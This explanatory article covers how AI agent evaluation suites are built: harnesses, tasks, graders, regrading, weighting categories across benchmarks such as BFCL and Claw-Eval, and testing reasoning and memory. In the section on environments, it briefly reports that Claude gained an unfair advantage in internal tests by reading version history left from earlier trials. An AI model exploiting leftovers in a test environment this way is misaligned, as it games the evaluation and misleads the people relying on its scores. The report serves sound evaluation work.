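# Evaluation suites for AI agents: combining tool-use, reasoning and memory tasks, and setting the grading rules

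## What is an agent evaluation suite made of?

An agent evaluation suite is a set of tasks for testing an AI agent, with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded at each task. Developers use suites to compare models, to find out what a new system can do, and to check that a change has not broken anything. The tasks in a suite usually share a broad aim. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, gives the example of a customer-support suite that covers refunds, cancellations and escalations.

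An agent is a language model together with the program that lets it take actions over many steps. The model needs the program because, on its own, it only turns text into text. To look up an order, for example, the model writes a request in an agreed format, naming a tool and the details to pass to it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop, which Wolfe describes in *Agent Evaluation*, repeats until the work is finished or a stopping condition applies.

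That program is the agent harness, which many papers call a scaffold. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and quoting it for the model alone can be misleading. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a restrictive harness can lower a capable model's score. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, counts each combination of model and harness as a separate agent, which gives 745 agents from 343 models.

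The evaluation harness is a separate program from the agent harness. It sets up the tasks, runs the agent on them, applies the grading rules and adds up the scores. The two are sometimes confused because they share the word "harness", but only the agent harness is part of what is being tested. If it stops waiting for a slow tool after ten seconds, that counts as a weakness of the agent. An error in the evaluation harness, such as loading the wrong database, may make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

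### Tasks, trials and outcomes

A task is one test with fixed inputs, a fixed environment and a stated condition of success. The environment is whatever the agent can act on, such as a database, a folder of code or a website. Krsteski and colleagues write a task as a pair, T = (I, s₀), where I is the instruction and s₀ is the environment's initial state. Harbor is a framework that runs agents in containers (sealed-off copies of a computer system), and the *Core Concepts* page of its documentation defines a task as the same two parts plus a test script.

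A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. Evaluators usually run several trials of each task because a model's output varies from run to run. Each trial produces a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and answers. It also produces an outcome, the state of the environment when the trial ends.

Anthropic's guide illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with a flight booking. An agent may finish with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the booking tool returned an error and the agent overlooked it, there is no reservation. The error appears in the transcript, but a hurried reader might miss it. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) warns that transcripts are easy to grade leniently, and describes a system that reconstructs the environment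 after each attempt and queries it so that its judges can check the actual records.

Checking the outcome is not always enough either. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) grade customer-service agents mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one. They concede that an agent could break the shop's policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still leave the right database behind. A grader would have to check the transcript to find the breach.

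A grader is the rule that turns a trial into a score. Code, a language model or a person can apply it, and one task can have several graders. Task writers test a grader with a known correct solution to the task, called a reference solution. In Harbor this is a script, which the Oracle agent runs in place of a real agent. If the grader rejects the result, the task, the grader or the script is faulty. If the grader accepts it, the task is solvable and the grader recognises at least one correct result, though it may still reject other correct results or accept wrong ones.

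These names are not standard. Many papers call a grader a verifier. According to the conversion table in Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, a Harbor "task" is a "sample" in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, and an Inspect "task" is a "dataset" in Harbor. "The number of tasks" therefore means different things in the two frameworks. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance and invited suggestions for terms that the field should standardise.

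### What changes from a question-and-answer test

An ordinary language-model test has a question, a reply and an answer key. An agent test also includes the environment the agent works in, and a fault there can raise or lower the score. Running out of memory can make several trials fail at once, while data left over from earlier trials can raise scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. Each trial therefore has to start from a clean copy of the environment.

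Errors also carry forward. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record at step two may do every later step correctly, but on the wrong order. If a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.98, and any mistake makes the task fail, then the chance of finishing correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. This explains why a model that rarely errs on single questions can fail a large share of long tasks. The calculation doesn't fit real agents exactly, because they can notice and repair mistakes, and one mistake often makes the next more likely.

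Finally, there can be many correct ways to complete a task. For example, an agent might look up the customer and then the order, or start from the order number. In τ-bench, the agent can take any path through the conversation and look up any information, provided that the final database matches the expected one and the customer receives the required information. Anthropic likewise advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Some of these approaches are hard to classify as right or wrong. On a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but it failed the task as written.

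### Three example tasks

*A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) lists planning and multi-step reasoning, tool use, self-reflection and memory among the core abilities that evaluators test, either in isolation or as part of a full task. The three small tasks below cover tool use, reasoning and memory, and recur throughout later sections.

| Task | Inputs | Permitted resources | Intended result |
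|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | A customer's message asking for a refund on the kettle in order 1047; the shop's refund policy | Tools that look up customers and orders, and a tool that issues refunds, all working on the shop's database | One refund of $40 to the card that paid for the order, no other change to the database, and a message telling the customer the amount |
| Scheduling | A written puzzle about four people who need one room | None beyond the model's own reasoning | A timetable that meets every condition |
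| Memory | Three separate conversations with the same user, the last of which asks where the next parcel will go | A notes file that the agent can write and read; no copy of the earlier conversations and no shop database | The delivery place that the user chose most recently |

The refund task is a cut-down version of the retail tasks in τ-bench, where the agent works with a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders that it can reach only through tools. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a paper on training agents, still uses the retail tasks of τ²-bench and their pass-or-fail check on the database. In our version, order 1047 contains a kettle at $40 and a toaster at $60, and it arrived eight days ago. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and only to the original means of payment. The environment fixes today's date, so the refund stays within the limit whenever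 the test runs. An obvious mistake is to refund the whole $100. The customer's message is fixed and contains everything the agent needs, whereas in τ-bench a language model plays the customer and can phrase the request differently each time.

In the scheduling task, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ema each need the room for one of four one-hour slots, starting at 9, 10, 11 and 12 o'clock. Ben must come before Dev, Ema must come directly after Chloe, and Dev cannot take the 12 o'clock slot. If Chloe starts at 9 or 10, with Ema right after her, Dev ends up at 12. Chloe must therefore start at 11, which gives Ben 9, Dev 10 and Ema 12. Current models will find this easy, and a real suite would use something harder, but a reader can check it by hand. The task has no database to inspect, so the grader can check only the agent's answer.

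In the memory task, the user asks in the first conversation for parcels to go to a neighbour, then in the second changes this to the locker at the station. The third conversation contains only the question, and the right answer is the locker. An agent that wrote down the first preference and never updated its notes will confidently name the neighbour. The three conversations make up one trial, so the evaluation harness must keep the notes file between conversations and wipe it between trials. Harbor supports multi-step tasks of this general kind, with a separate instruction and tests for each step.

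### Three separate decisions

Suite builders have to decide what each task is, how to score a trial, and what score counts as a pass. Published results often combine these into a single percentage, though each can change without the others. *AgencyBench* (2026) separates the score from the pass mark. A script scores each piece of work from 0 to 10, and a task counts as passed at 60% or more. Raising the pass mark to 80% would not change any scores but could turn passes into failures.

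Krsteski and colleagues showed how much the pass rate can depend on the number of checks a trial must satisfy. They rescored stored trials from three benchmarks that apply several checks to a task, and changed only that number. When every check had to succeed, agents passed 80% of trials on τ²-bench and 15% on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work. When half the checks were enough, the figures rose to 98.5% and 35%. On a set of legal tasks with about 60 checks each, the pass rate rose from 0.2% to 30%.

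Krsteski and colleagues found that agents ranked almost the same under the all-checks rule as under the average share of checks passed (rank correlations of 0.975 or higher). But their comparisons covered only five, seven and eighteen agents, and they do not treat the result as general.

### Regrading and re-running

That recalculation was possible because the results of the individual checks still existed. Regrading means applying a grader again to stored trials, while re-running means having the agent produce new ones.

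Regrading finished runs costs much less than running the agents again. Krsteski and colleagues quote a figure of roughly $40,000 for a large sweep of fresh agent runs. Harbor's *Regrade* documents a command that copies the recorded logs and files of a finished trial into a new one and runs a new grader on them, without starting an agent or changing the original trial. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that Inspect can also delay scoring until after a run and later apply a different grader to the saved log, keeping the old scores beside the new ones.

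Regrading old trials and running new ones also measure different things. If an agent passed the refund task in 6 of 10 trials and someone then fixes a fault in the grader, regrading the same ten trials might give 7 passes. When the grader is ordinary code, the fix explains the whole difference, and anyone can read the transcript of the trial whose verdict changed to check whether the new verdict is fair. If ten new trials give 7 passes, the extra pass might come from the fix, from chance, or from a change in the model or the machine. But only new trials can show whether the agent would do as well again.

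Regrading requires saved evidence from the original run. If the evaluation harness kept the transcripts of the refund task but not the final databases, a grader that compares databases can't run unless someone can rebuild the final state by replaying the recorded actions. Harbor will not regrade a trial if a file the new grader needs is missing, or if the new grader inspects the agent's live environment, which no longer exists.

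Regrading also cannot fix a fault in the agent's instructions. Anthropic describes a problem found in Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, where an instruction could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. If the maintainers change the tests to accept the script in any location, they can regrade the old trials, as long as the script is among the saved files. If they add the location to the instruction instead, they have to run the agent again, because the old trials don't show what it would have done with the clearer wording.

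## How are tasks with and without tools combined in one suite?

Most agent suites contain several kinds of task, because a failure on any one kind can have many causes. An agent that refunds the wrong amount may have called the wrong tool, or called the right ones and misread the shop's policy. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort by cause 648 cases in which an agent failed a workflow task in all three trials. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 2.5%, and acting on an assumption without reading the available data for 21.9%. A low score on tasks with tools is therefore weak evidence that an agent is bad at using tools. Tasks without tools, such as the scheduling puzzle, help show whether the agent also reasons badly when it has nothing to look up.

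Mixing the two kinds of task in one suite makes the total score harder to interpret. If half the tasks need tools, an agent that passes all of those and none of the others gets the same average as one that passes half of each kind.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 language models in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game and a shopping site. The number of test tasks ranged from 20 card games to 300 database tasks, and average scores ranged from 3.5 on lateral-thinking puzzles to 30.7 on shopping. It weighted each environment by the inverse of its average score so that the easy environments wouldn't dominate the total. One point on the puzzles therefore counted almost nine times as much as one point on shopping, and the weights depended on which models were in the first round of tests.

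GAIA, also from 2023, combines web search with reasoning in each of its 466 questions, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the search or the reasoning failed. People answered 92% of the questions correctly.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests how well models use tools, mostly by checking the function calls, or tool requests, that they write. Patil, Mao and colleagues report in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models excel at single-turn calls but still have trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results. Version 4 of the leaderboard puts most of its weight on these harder areas.

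The task counts below come from *BFCL-v4*, the benchmark's page in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing framework that includes it. The page lists 22 sets with 5,106 tasks, of which 5,090 count towards the overall score.

| Category | Tasks | Share of scored tasks | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn calls, functions curated by experts ("non-live") | 1,150 | 22.6% | 10% |
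| Single-turn calls, functions contributed by users ("live") | 1,351 | 26.5% | 10% |
| No call should be made | 1,124 | 22.1% | 10% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 800 | 15.7% | 30% |
| Web search | 200 | 3.9% | 20% |
| Memory | 465 | 9.1% | 20% |

The leaderboard also measures format sensitivity, which is how much a model's accuracy depends on the prompt's format, but reports it separately and gives it no weight.

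On average, a web-search task counts more than 13 times as much as a live single-turn task. The effect is visible in a sample run that EvalScope prints for the model Qwen-plus, with ten tasks from each set. The model scored 85% on both kinds of single-turn call, 95% on the no-call tasks, 37.5% on multi-turn conversations, 55% on web search and 16.7% on memory. The published weights turn this into

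The weighted average is 0.1 × 85 + 0.1 × 85 + 0.1 × 95 + 0.3 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 55 + 0.2 × 16.7 = 52.1%.

But the model passed 132 of the 210 scored tasks (62.9%). If its pass rate in each set stayed the same on the full benchmark, it would pass about 72% of all tasks and still get an overall score of about 52%.

Some developers skip the web search category because it needs an account with an outside search service. If they count it as zero, no model can score above 80%, and Qwen-plus would drop to 41.1%. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) instead removes the category and rescales the other weights to total 100%, which would give Qwen-plus 51.4%. The paper warns that scores calculated this way are not directly comparable with the official ones.

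The categories are also less varied than their task counts suggest. The 465 memory tasks are 155 questions, each asked with three kinds of memory store. In *AgenticQwen* (2026), the model Qwen3-235B scored 14.2% and 15.5% with two of the stores and 47.1% with the third. The official memory score is the average of the three, 25.6%, which is at least 10 percentage points from each of them.

A category's name can also mislead readers. Two of the four multi-turn sets are built around a turn where a tool or a detail is missing and the agent should ask for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) found that the official score never covers that turn. Telling Gemma-4-31B to ask before guessing raised its rate of right decisions by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four sets. The two sets with missing tools or details make up about 15% of the overall score, and a reader could easily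 mistake that share for a measure of whether an agent knows when to ask.

### Claw-Eval

Claw-Eval has 300 tasks in three groups and nine categories.

| Group | Tasks | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| General: workflows using services such as email, calendars and customer records | 161 | Easy (71), medium (47), hard (43) |
| Multimodal: work with videos, documents and images, or the production of visual material | 101 | Video (52), documents and images (22), code (27) |
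| Multi-turn dialogue: consultations with a simulated user who reveals facts only when asked | 38 | STEM (10), social science (13), business (15) |

Every task uses the same schema to declare its instruction, tools, environment and grading rules. In every trial, the evaluation harness adds the grading files only after the agent has stopped. The schema is general enough that the team could import 50 tasks from existing benchmarks alongside 250 new ones, although the team had to rebuild the environment for each import.

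Even with a common format, designers have to decide how many tasks of each kind to include. Ye and colleagues set no target ratio between the groups and covered each as far as they could find distinct material. General tasks make up 54% of the suite as a result, so that share is a poor measure of their importance.

Model rankings change between the groups. The figures below show the percentage of tasks each model passed in all three trials, for five of the nine models that took all three groups.

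| Model | General | Multi-turn | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 24.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 60.2 | 60.5 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9 | 65.8 | 15.8 |
| GLM 5V Turbo | 52.8 | 57.9 | 13.9 |
| MiMo V2 Omni | 52.2 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Some of these changes are too small to mean much, such as GPT 5.4 overtaking Claude Opus 4.6 on multimodal tasks by 26 tasks to 25. The difference between GLM 5V Turbo and MiMo V2 Omni is much more convincing, and the General results alone would not show it. The two are one task apart on General, but GLM passed 22 of the 38 dialogues and MiMo passed only 6.

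The multimodal group also mixes several kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 share the lead on video, GPT 5.4 leads on documents and images, and MiMo V2 Omni leads on code, again by a single task.

### Choosing the tasks

To measure what tools add, a designer can give an agent the same questions with and without tools and keep everything else fixed. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 scheduling puzzles by reasoning alone, and 70 when it can also run code. The agent might have gained 18 puzzles and lost 8, perhaps because it relied on a faulty program, and only a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison would show this. If the two conditions used different puzzles, the gain of ten might only mean that one set was easier. Some results will also change by chance, so each puzzle needs several trials in both conditions.

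The refund task is harder to run without tools, because the order is in the database. A version without tools would put the order record and the policy in the instruction and ask how much to refund. If an agent correctly answers $40 here but refunds $100 in the full task, it can apply the policy, and its problem is finding or using the records. BFCL makes a similar but narrower comparison by running web search with and without snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. In *AgenticQwen*, Qwen3-235B scored 57% with snippets and 36% without.

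A suite also needs tasks where the right action is to call no tool. In one BFCL example, the user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only available tool calculates body mass index, so the agent should not call it. These tasks are easy to pass for the wrong reason, because a model that never calls a tool gets all of them right. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports almost perfect scores on this category for models that struggle even with simple calls. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one fine-tuned model gained 7 points on no-call tasks, which alone would look like better judgement, but lost 57 points on the expert-curated calls.

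A suite should therefore include both tasks that need no tool call and similar tasks that do, and score the two kinds separately. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The refund task pairs naturally with one in which the customer's kettle arrived 45 days ago, and the agent should look up the order but not issue a refund.

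A suite needs more tasks if it has to detect smaller differences. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. In a suite of 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. A rise in the pass rate from 50% to 75% means that ten more tasks pass, which is easy to notice, but a rise from 80% to 82% is smaller than a single task. Mature agents therefore need larger suites. Scoring each category separately also requires more tasks. For example, one task in Claw-Eval's STEM category is worth ten points.

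Tasks drawn from an agent's failures also bias comparisons against that agent. If a team collects 40 requests that its current agent got wrong, that agent will score near zero on them, and almost any replacement will look better, even one that fails on just as many ordinary requests. These tasks can show whether the team has fixed known faults. To compare two agents fairly, the team also needs tasks chosen without looking at either agent's results.

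Tasks should also vary in difficulty, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help distinguish between agents. Anthropic suggests moving tasks that an agent has mastered into a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100% and a drop signals that a change has broken something. Harder tasks then replace them in the main suite. In Claw-Eval, the General tasks get harder as they involve more services, and all 14 models did worse at each step from easy to hard.

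Harder tasks can still be too similar. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage as a separate aim and measures it by the sequences of tools that the tasks require. Task writers normally write a story first and then work out which tools it needs, but Keren and colleagues start with the tools. Their program generates thousands of plausible tool sequences, groups similar ones and picks a representative from each group. A language model then writes a customer request to fit each chosen sequence. Another agent, given partial hints, checks that each task is solvable. Finally, the program makes the tasks harder with vaguer customers and misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

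Applying this method to the three domains of τ²-bench more than doubled the number of distinct tool combinations. Gemini 3 Flash, which had scored between 82% and 94% on the original tasks, scored between 28% and 61% on the new ones. The customers also became less helpful, so the drop can't be attributed to broader coverage alone. Still, the result shows that a near-ceiling score on the original tasks was a poor guide to how the agent would perform on other tasks in the same domains.

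### Choosing the weights

A plain average over tasks weights each category by its number of tasks, while an average of the category scores weights all categories equally. In the invented example below, a suite has 60 tool tasks, 30 reasoning tasks and 10 memory tasks.

| | Tool tasks (60) | Reasoning tasks (30) | Memory tasks (10) | Average over tasks | Average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
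| Agent A | 80% | 70% | 20% | 71% | 56.7% |
| Agent B | 65% | 70% | 60% | 66% | 65% |

Agent A scores higher in the average over tasks and Agent B in the average over categories, although both averages use the same trials. The agents are equal on reasoning, so only the other two weights matter. If tool tasks have weight t and memory tasks weight m, A's lead is 15t − 40m. A is ahead only when tool tasks carry more than 2.67 times the weight of memory tasks. That ratio is 6 in the average over tasks and 1 in the average over categories.

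The same thing happens with Claw-Eval's published results. The overall figure counts each of the 199 General and multi-turn tasks equally, which puts MiMo V2 Omni at 45.2%, DeepSeek V3.2 at 40.2% and Kimi K2.5 at 37.2%. Weighting the two groups equally reverses the order, with Kimi at 38.1%, DeepSeek at 36.9% and MiMo at 34.0%.

Neither average is correct in general. Weighting by task sets each category's importance by how many tasks were written for it, while weighting by category makes the total depend heavily on small groups. With equal group weights in Claw-Eval, one dialogue counts as much as four General tasks, even if the agent passes it by luck. Where a suite serves a particular product, its owner can base the weights on use. A shop that gets nine refund requests for every question about a stored preference has a reason to weight them nine to one, unless mistakes of one kind do much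 more harm. General-purpose leaderboards have no single pattern of use to draw on, and BFCL's 40% weight for web search and memory is a judgement about what deserves attention.

### Running many benchmarks through one harness

Evaluators can combine existing benchmarks instead of writing a new suite. But each benchmark usually comes with its own agent harness, so a difference in scores between two benchmarks may come from the harness rather than the tasks. Two large projects have tried to address this problem.

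*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Few earlier results were comparable, because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same agent harness, and some models had results only without tools. The project used one evaluation harness throughout but allowed different agent harnesses, including a general-purpose one tried on three benchmarks.

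The general-purpose harness usually did worse than one designed for the benchmark. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where they repair software. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, put every model into the same agent harness but kept each benchmark's own rule for success. They ran more than 400,000 trials across seven benchmarks and 15 models. Some scores rose and others fell compared with the originally published results. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on AgentBench's database tasks, mostly because a structured format for tool calls replaced a text format that the model often got wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 11 to 36 points in the three domains of τ²-bench.

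Rankings also changed. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o originally beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the shared harness it lost 28.7% to 55.7%. GPT-4o is the stronger model by most other measures, so this result is better evidence of a poor fit between model and harness than of GPT-3.5's ability. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. The common limit of 20 steps may also have hurt some models; DeepSeek V3.2 ran out of steps in about a quarter of its failures. A shared harness can therefore still suit some models better than others, even though it puts them all under the same conditions.

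It also doesn't keep outside conditions, such as the state of the web, constant. Zhu and colleagues ran BFCL's web-search tasks on the live web and then on saved copies of the reference pages. Qwen3-30B scored 24.5% on the live web and 59.0% on the saved pages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.0% and 78.5%. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked automated visitors. The saved collection was also smaller and cleaner, so the gap doesn't reflect the web's unreliability alone.

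### One score or several

Anyone choosing one agent must weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, and an overall score with public weights does this openly. Fixing the weights in advance also stops a developer from advertising whichever category came out best. A single score makes it easy to check each new version of a product, and it is usually steadier than a category score because it draws on more tasks.

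But an average score can hide what a buyer needs to know. In Zhu and colleagues' shared harness, Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.1% on BFCL's expert-curated single-turn calls and 24.4% on τ-bench retail, while GPT-5 mini scored 54.8% and 59.1%. Their averages are close, at 54% and 57%, but a shop looking for a customer-service agent should clearly prefer GPT-5 mini for its retail score. Kapoor and colleagues add that a score may leave out cost and harm. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. On web benchmarks, an agent that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that leaks the user's credit card number.

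When a suite publishes each category's score and task count beside the total, readers can apply their own weights. They can also see which comparisons don't depend on the weights. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in all three groups of Claw-Eval, so no choice of weights could put Gemini ahead. A large enough weight on multimodal tasks would reverse the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, but that reversal would depend on a single task.

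## How are reasoning and memory tested, and what counts as a memory task?

A grader sees only the agent's answers, tool calls and saved files. None of these shows reasoning or memory directly, so evaluators infer each from tasks the agent is unlikely to get right without it. In the memory task, for example, the answer "the locker" is evidence of memory only if the question doesn't mention the locker, the agent can't reread the earlier conversations, and a guess would probably be wrong.

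### Reasoning tasks without tools

Evaluators usually grade the final answer to a reasoning task and ignore the written reasoning before it. Different arguments can be correct, just as different sequences of tool calls can. On the scheduling puzzle, one agent might start from Dev's slot while another lists all 24 possible timetables. Checking every step also takes an expert or a judge model (a language model used as a grader), which adds cost and errors. And the written reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, because a model can write a faulty argument and still give the right timetable.

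Evaluators can learn about an agent's reasoning by changing how much of it the agent may do. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Gemma 4 31B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with exact-answer checking. The model solved 459 problems with its first drafts and 475 when it could revise those same drafts, so the difference comes from the revisions.

Guessing inflates scores on tasks with few possible answers. If an agent can solve a share s of the tasks and guesses the rest with probability g of being right, its expected pass rate is s + (1 − s)g. An agent that can solve 60% will score about 70% on questions with four options and 80% on yes-or-no questions. The scheduling task requires a whole timetable, and a random one is right 1 time in 24. But an agent that applies the first two conditions and overlooks the third has three timetables to guess from, so it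 will pass a third of the time.

A model may also have seen the task during training, a problem known as contamination. The MATH500 problems come from a 2021 dataset, so Gemma's score can't show how much of its success is recall. In the scheduling puzzle, changing a condition so that the answer changes too is a better check than renaming the four people, which leaves the pattern the same. If the puzzle bars Ben from 9 o'clock instead of barring Dev from 12, the only valid timetable gives Chloe 9, Ema 10, Ben 11 and Dev 12. All four slots differ from the original, so an agent that recites the old answer fails. If an agent does much worse on altered puzzles of the same difficulty, contamination is a likely cause.

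### Three kinds of memory

The word "memory" has at least three meanings in agent testing. The simplest is text still in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. If the agent harness resends the whole conversation with every call, an agent can answer a question about a message from ten turns earlier without a memory store, so the test mainly measures reading.

Memory can also mean notes kept in an external store, such as a text file or database. The notes remain available after a conversation ends or outgrows the context window, but the agent has to decide what to save and find it again later. The delivery-preference task tests this kind of memory.

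Finally, some agents learn across tasks. An agent might discover that a shop's refund tool rejects amounts with a dollar sign, and use this the next time a customer wants a refund. Evaluators test this by comparing results on new tasks with and without the stored lessons. *MemoryArena* (2026) uses tasks that run over several sessions, where the agent needs information from earlier sessions to carry out later ones. Yehudai and colleagues instead divide memory by content into past interactions (episodic), facts (semantic) and ways of doing things (procedural), though one notes file can hold all three.

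Whether a memory task counts as a tool task depends on the agent's harness. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), the agent stores a note by calling a function named memory_add with a title and some content, and it has similar functions for deleting and listing notes. These calls have the same form as a call that issues a refund, so keeping notes this way is tool use. Another harness might summarise each conversation automatically and put the summary in the next prompt, so that the model never calls a tool. A third might keep all three conversations in the context window, which would turn the delivery task into a reading exercise. A suite that reports "tasks without tools" should therefore specify what kind of memory the agent had. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tests the harness itself by running a memory benchmark on the built-in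 memory of several agent frameworks.

### Keeping notes in a limited store

BFCL V4's memory category tests both saving information and using it later. The agent first goes through a set of conversations and saves what it expects to need, then uses this store to answer 155 questions. The store can be key-value (separate named records), vector (passages retrieved by similarity of meaning) or recursive summary (a single running text of at most 10,000 characters). The official scorer marks each final answer as valid or invalid.

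In *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the tool for adding an entry returns an error when the memory store is full, and the agent has to delete something it can spare before trying again. Repeating the call without deleting anything fails again, and clearing the whole store destroys facts that later questions need. The paper also traces one wrong answer to a note that had lost a negation. If a user says they are not married and the note reads "married", the agent can retrieve the note correctly and still answer wrongly.

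Chen and colleagues trained the xLAM model on cases where the memory store is full. Its average memory score rose from 34.5% to 50.5%. Scores across ten runs of the untrained model had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points. Most of the gain came from the key-value store, where the score rose from 11.5% to 41.9%, while the score with the vector store rose by less than two points.

The agent's procedure can matter even more. Yan and colleagues ran the same Gemma 4 31B model with several procedures for planning, searching and deciding how long to reason. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

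| Procedure | Key-value | Vector | Recursive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and Budget | 18.1 | 16.1 | 58.7 |
| BATS | 36.1 | 39.4 | 63.9 |
| LATS | 44.5 | 49.7 | 60.0 |
| PORA agent, always reasoning briefly | 74.2 | 71.0 | 79.4 |
| PORA agent, choosing how long to reason | 77.4 | 81.3 | 81.3 |

PORA was designed to teach an agent when longer reasoning helps. Choosing when to reason longer added 2 to 10 points, but the agent was already far ahead of the others without it, so most of its lead must come from other parts of the procedure.

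The 155 questions are also not fully independent, because they draw on only five sets of conversations, with 25 to 50 questions each. One badly managed memory store can therefore spoil dozens of answers. To account for this, Yan and colleagues treated each set as a unit. With only five units, even an agent that wins on every set can't get a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) below 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

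### Questions about long histories

*LongMemEval*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), tests chat assistants with 500 questions about past conversations with a user. Each item has a series of dated conversations, a question with its own date, and either a short answer or a description of a good response. The standard version has about 115,000 tokens (word fragments) of history per question, and a longer one has about 1.5 million. The relevant facts usually come up in passing. For example, the user might ask for help with car insurance rather than announce a new car. The seven question types cover facts from the user or the assistant, preferences, information spread over several conversations, changed facts and dates.

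Because the answers can take many forms, Wu and colleagues use GPT-4o to judge them, with separate instructions for several question types. The judge accepts answers that are off by one day on questions about dates. For most question types, it also accepts a response that contains all the steps to the right answer, so written reasoning can earn credit. In a check on 30 questions of each type, the judge agreed with human experts on about 97% of responses overall and at least 90% for every type.

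*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, which has 2,071 questions on texts of between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens. The agent receives each text in pieces, with an instruction to memorise them, and answers questions at the end. The benchmark covers four skills: finding facts ("accurate retrieval"), learning from examples ("test-time learning"), understanding a whole text ("long-range understanding") and replacing outdated facts ("selective forgetting"). Most tasks are scored by accuracy. Novel summaries get an F1 score, which combines completeness and precision, and film recommendations are scored by how many of the right films appear in the top five.

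| Agent | Retrieval | Learning | Understanding | Forgetting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, text in the window | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 53.0 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, text in the window | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with keyword search | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with MemGPT | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 21.1 |

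MemGPT and Mem0 are dedicated memory systems, yet both did worse than simple keyword search with the same model. The size of the text pieces Mem0 received may explain part of its deficit. To save money, Hu and colleagues always gave it 4,096-token pieces, whereas some other agents received 512-token pieces on several tasks, and smaller pieces tended to help with retrieval.

Hu and colleagues also adapted LongMemEval by asking 300 questions about five dialogues of about 355,000 tokens each. GPT-5-mini answered 63.3% correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 55.7%. These scores cannot be compared with those on the original, where each question has its own history.

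### Organising the notes

Many questions in these benchmarks need only one or two passages from the history, which a search can find without organised notes. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces StructMemEval, a set of tasks that people would solve by organising their notes. It has 544 questions on 73 conversations. Some tasks require the agent to work out family or company relationships from scattered remarks. Others require it to track changes, such as a user moving house, or to work out who owes whom after a long list of payments.

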